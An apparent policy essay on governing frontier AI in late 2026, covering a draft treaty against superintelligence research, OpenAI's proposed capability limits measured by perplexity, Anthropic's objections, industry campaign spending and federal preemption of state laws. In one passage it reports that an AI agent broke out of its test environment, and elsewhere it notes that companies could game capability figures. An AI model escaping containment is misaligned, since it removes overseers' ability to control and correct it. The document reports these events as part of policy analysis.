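The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, which makes the ban more practical than it sounds. They also admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A government that keeps track of thousands of scientists could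 misuse that information, and a scientist with a promising idea may not know whether it leads towards superintelligence until she has tried it.

Sanctions and limits on chip sales would be the first response to a country that refused to take part. If those failed, members could act directly to disrupt its project. That threat might work against a small country, but hardly anyone would want to test it against one with nuclear weapons.

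The drafters admit that their treaty would also mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, exposing companies' secrets to inspectors and hurting investors, and that it might last for decades. They accept that there is no political will for it yet and suggest starting with exchanges of information. They also think an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries would gain perhaps two years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

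The drafters' claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient depended on countries adopting it at once. A year later, that claim looks weaker, because the drafters wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of that process. A treaty signed now might have to restrict how companies run some existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

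### The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argued that competition has benefits but that people must make deliberate choices about superintelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

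They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time, and its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The companies might agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below a certain number until people could reliably monitor what it did.

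A week earlier, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested this measure. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it during a model's first stage of training, before they teach the model to do a job.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he had three objections to perplexity, which *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full. The measure covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and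 learns from the results, and this has made models much more capable with almost no change in perplexity. A company could also make its figure look worse without weakening its model. And if an agreement limited only the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Kaplan added that perplexity is still a far better measure of capability than the total computing used in training. That is a problem for the draft treaty, which relies on that total, and for state laws that use it to decide which models they cover. The best answer is probably to use several measures, including tests of the finished model. An outside body could also calculate perplexity on text that no company had seen, which would make companies' figures comparable and some kinds of cheating harder.

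The proposal's larger gaps are political. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Constantin also reports that, in the proposal, OpenAI said it had halted work on its strongest models in September when an AI agent broke out of its test environment. Downes (2026) therefore goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment with the same title as the proposal, when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it chooses. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law, so even willing companies might need a government's help.

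Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but their proposal gives society no way to do so. Voters could decide how much risk is acceptable, whether AI may improve itself, and what a company must prove before it continues, though they can't usefully choose between a perplexity of 5 and one of 4. A legislature could write those decisions into law, have a technical agency translate them into a numerical limit, and require a new public decision before anyone raised it. The legislature would also have to be free to decide that the limit should never rise. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so under their plan the public would join the discussion after the companies had already decided to continue.

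### Where the public's wishes get lost

The AI industry may spend money to defeat a legislator who writes such a law. Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act and became what Gold calls a top target of the industry. Leading the Future, a fund that started in 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million, spent over $7.6 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, instead of addressing AI. Bores lost the primary, but it is impossible to know whether the spending caused his defeat, because he had several opponents and candidates lose for many reasons.

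The campaign could influence AI policy even if it changed few votes. At the same price, $100 million pays for only about 13 such campaigns in a country with 535 members of Congress and thousands of state legislators, but no legislator knows who will be targeted next. One who cares moderately about AI safety can avoid the risk by working on something else, and no voter will notice the bill she didn't write. Money from Anthropic on the other side may make some legislators braver, but it also means that AI companies help pay for both sides of the argument about how to regulate them.

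Congress could also undo what the states have done. A draft of the Great American AI Act would set up a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft has supporters in both parties, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December. There is a good democratic argument for overriding the states, since Californians are about 12% of Americans but a limit that California places on OpenAI affects everyone who uses ChatGPT. Companies also have a reasonable complaint if 50 states require 50 different safety reports.

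However, Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it often does with pollution. Overriding state rules is only as democratic as the federal rules that replace them. Thomas Woodside, whose group sponsors both California bills, thinks AI could begin to improve itself fully in 2027, well within the three years. He may be wrong about the date, but if he is right, a weak federal law would have blocked the states when their limits mattered most.

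Voters and legislators also can't judge AI development when they can't see the evidence about it. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate reason, and anyone who wants AI to slow down should take it seriously. But without that evidence, readers have to trust both METR and Anthropic.

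Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help, but a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when they become embarrassing. Public disclosure has limits in banking too, since publishing everything about a weak bank could cause a panic. Government examiners therefore see banks' private records and can order changes confidentially. AB 1's evaluators could do something similar for AI companies if the state paid them well enough to resist the companies' job offers.

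To reduce secrecy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested the more drastic step of forbidding companies to use a model for AI research until they have released it to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the incentives would be too perverse, because a company eager to use a dangerous model internally would have a reason to release it to everyone first.

Finally, if a state limits training inside its borders, a company can train elsewhere. A state can prevent much of this by regulating any developer that does business there, since few would abandon customers in California. Countries have a harder problem, because another government may welcome the company and its data centres. Moving takes years when a company depends on particular power supplies and staff, but a foreign rival doesn't have to move at all. The draft treaty's figure of six months for an American pause is a guess, and chip controls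 might lengthen it. That estimate is still a strong reason for a country that wants a long pause to seek partners, as the race game would suggest.

### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. If complying with a safety law cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. The smaller company may give up, leaving the public with fewer developers, each with more power over what people can use. A large company might even welcome such a law, and LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture is a version of this suspicion.

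Legislators can reduce the danger by exempting smaller firms. The RAISE Act's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and Mowshowitz argues that California's new bills would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because their important restrictions apply only to frontier developers. This is a good answer to the charge that the bills favour those companies over small ones, but it is less complete for a company growing towards the threshold, which will face the whole cost of compliance at once.

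The effect on competition also depends on the kind of rule. An expensive licence favours companies that can afford lawyers. A fixed limit on capability helps the leader's competitors, because the leader has to stop at the limit while they catch up. The draft treaty's ceiling would protect existing companies most of all, since they could keep selling models larger than any a newcomer could legally train. A government that adopted such a ceiling would have good reason to regulate those companies' prices or require them to give competitors access.

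The other main objection is that limits delay inventions that would save lives and create wealth. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, because an agency that can stop training runs will sometimes stop a harmless one, and patients who might have benefited from it won't know who to blame.

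Some measures may sacrifice less progress than others. Disclosure sacrifices very little. A limit on research computing leaves existing models available, and hospitals could use the chips that a company can't use to train their successor. A ban on all large general models sacrifices more, so anyone proposing one has to believe that the danger is large enough to justify the loss, and should acknowledge that loss.

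Legislators could also make a limit expire after, say, two years unless they vote to renew it. This would force them to look at new evidence and make it harder for an agency to keep a restriction out of habit. But the companies could then end the limit by blocking a single renewal vote, and they would have two years to prepare and at least $100 million to spend.
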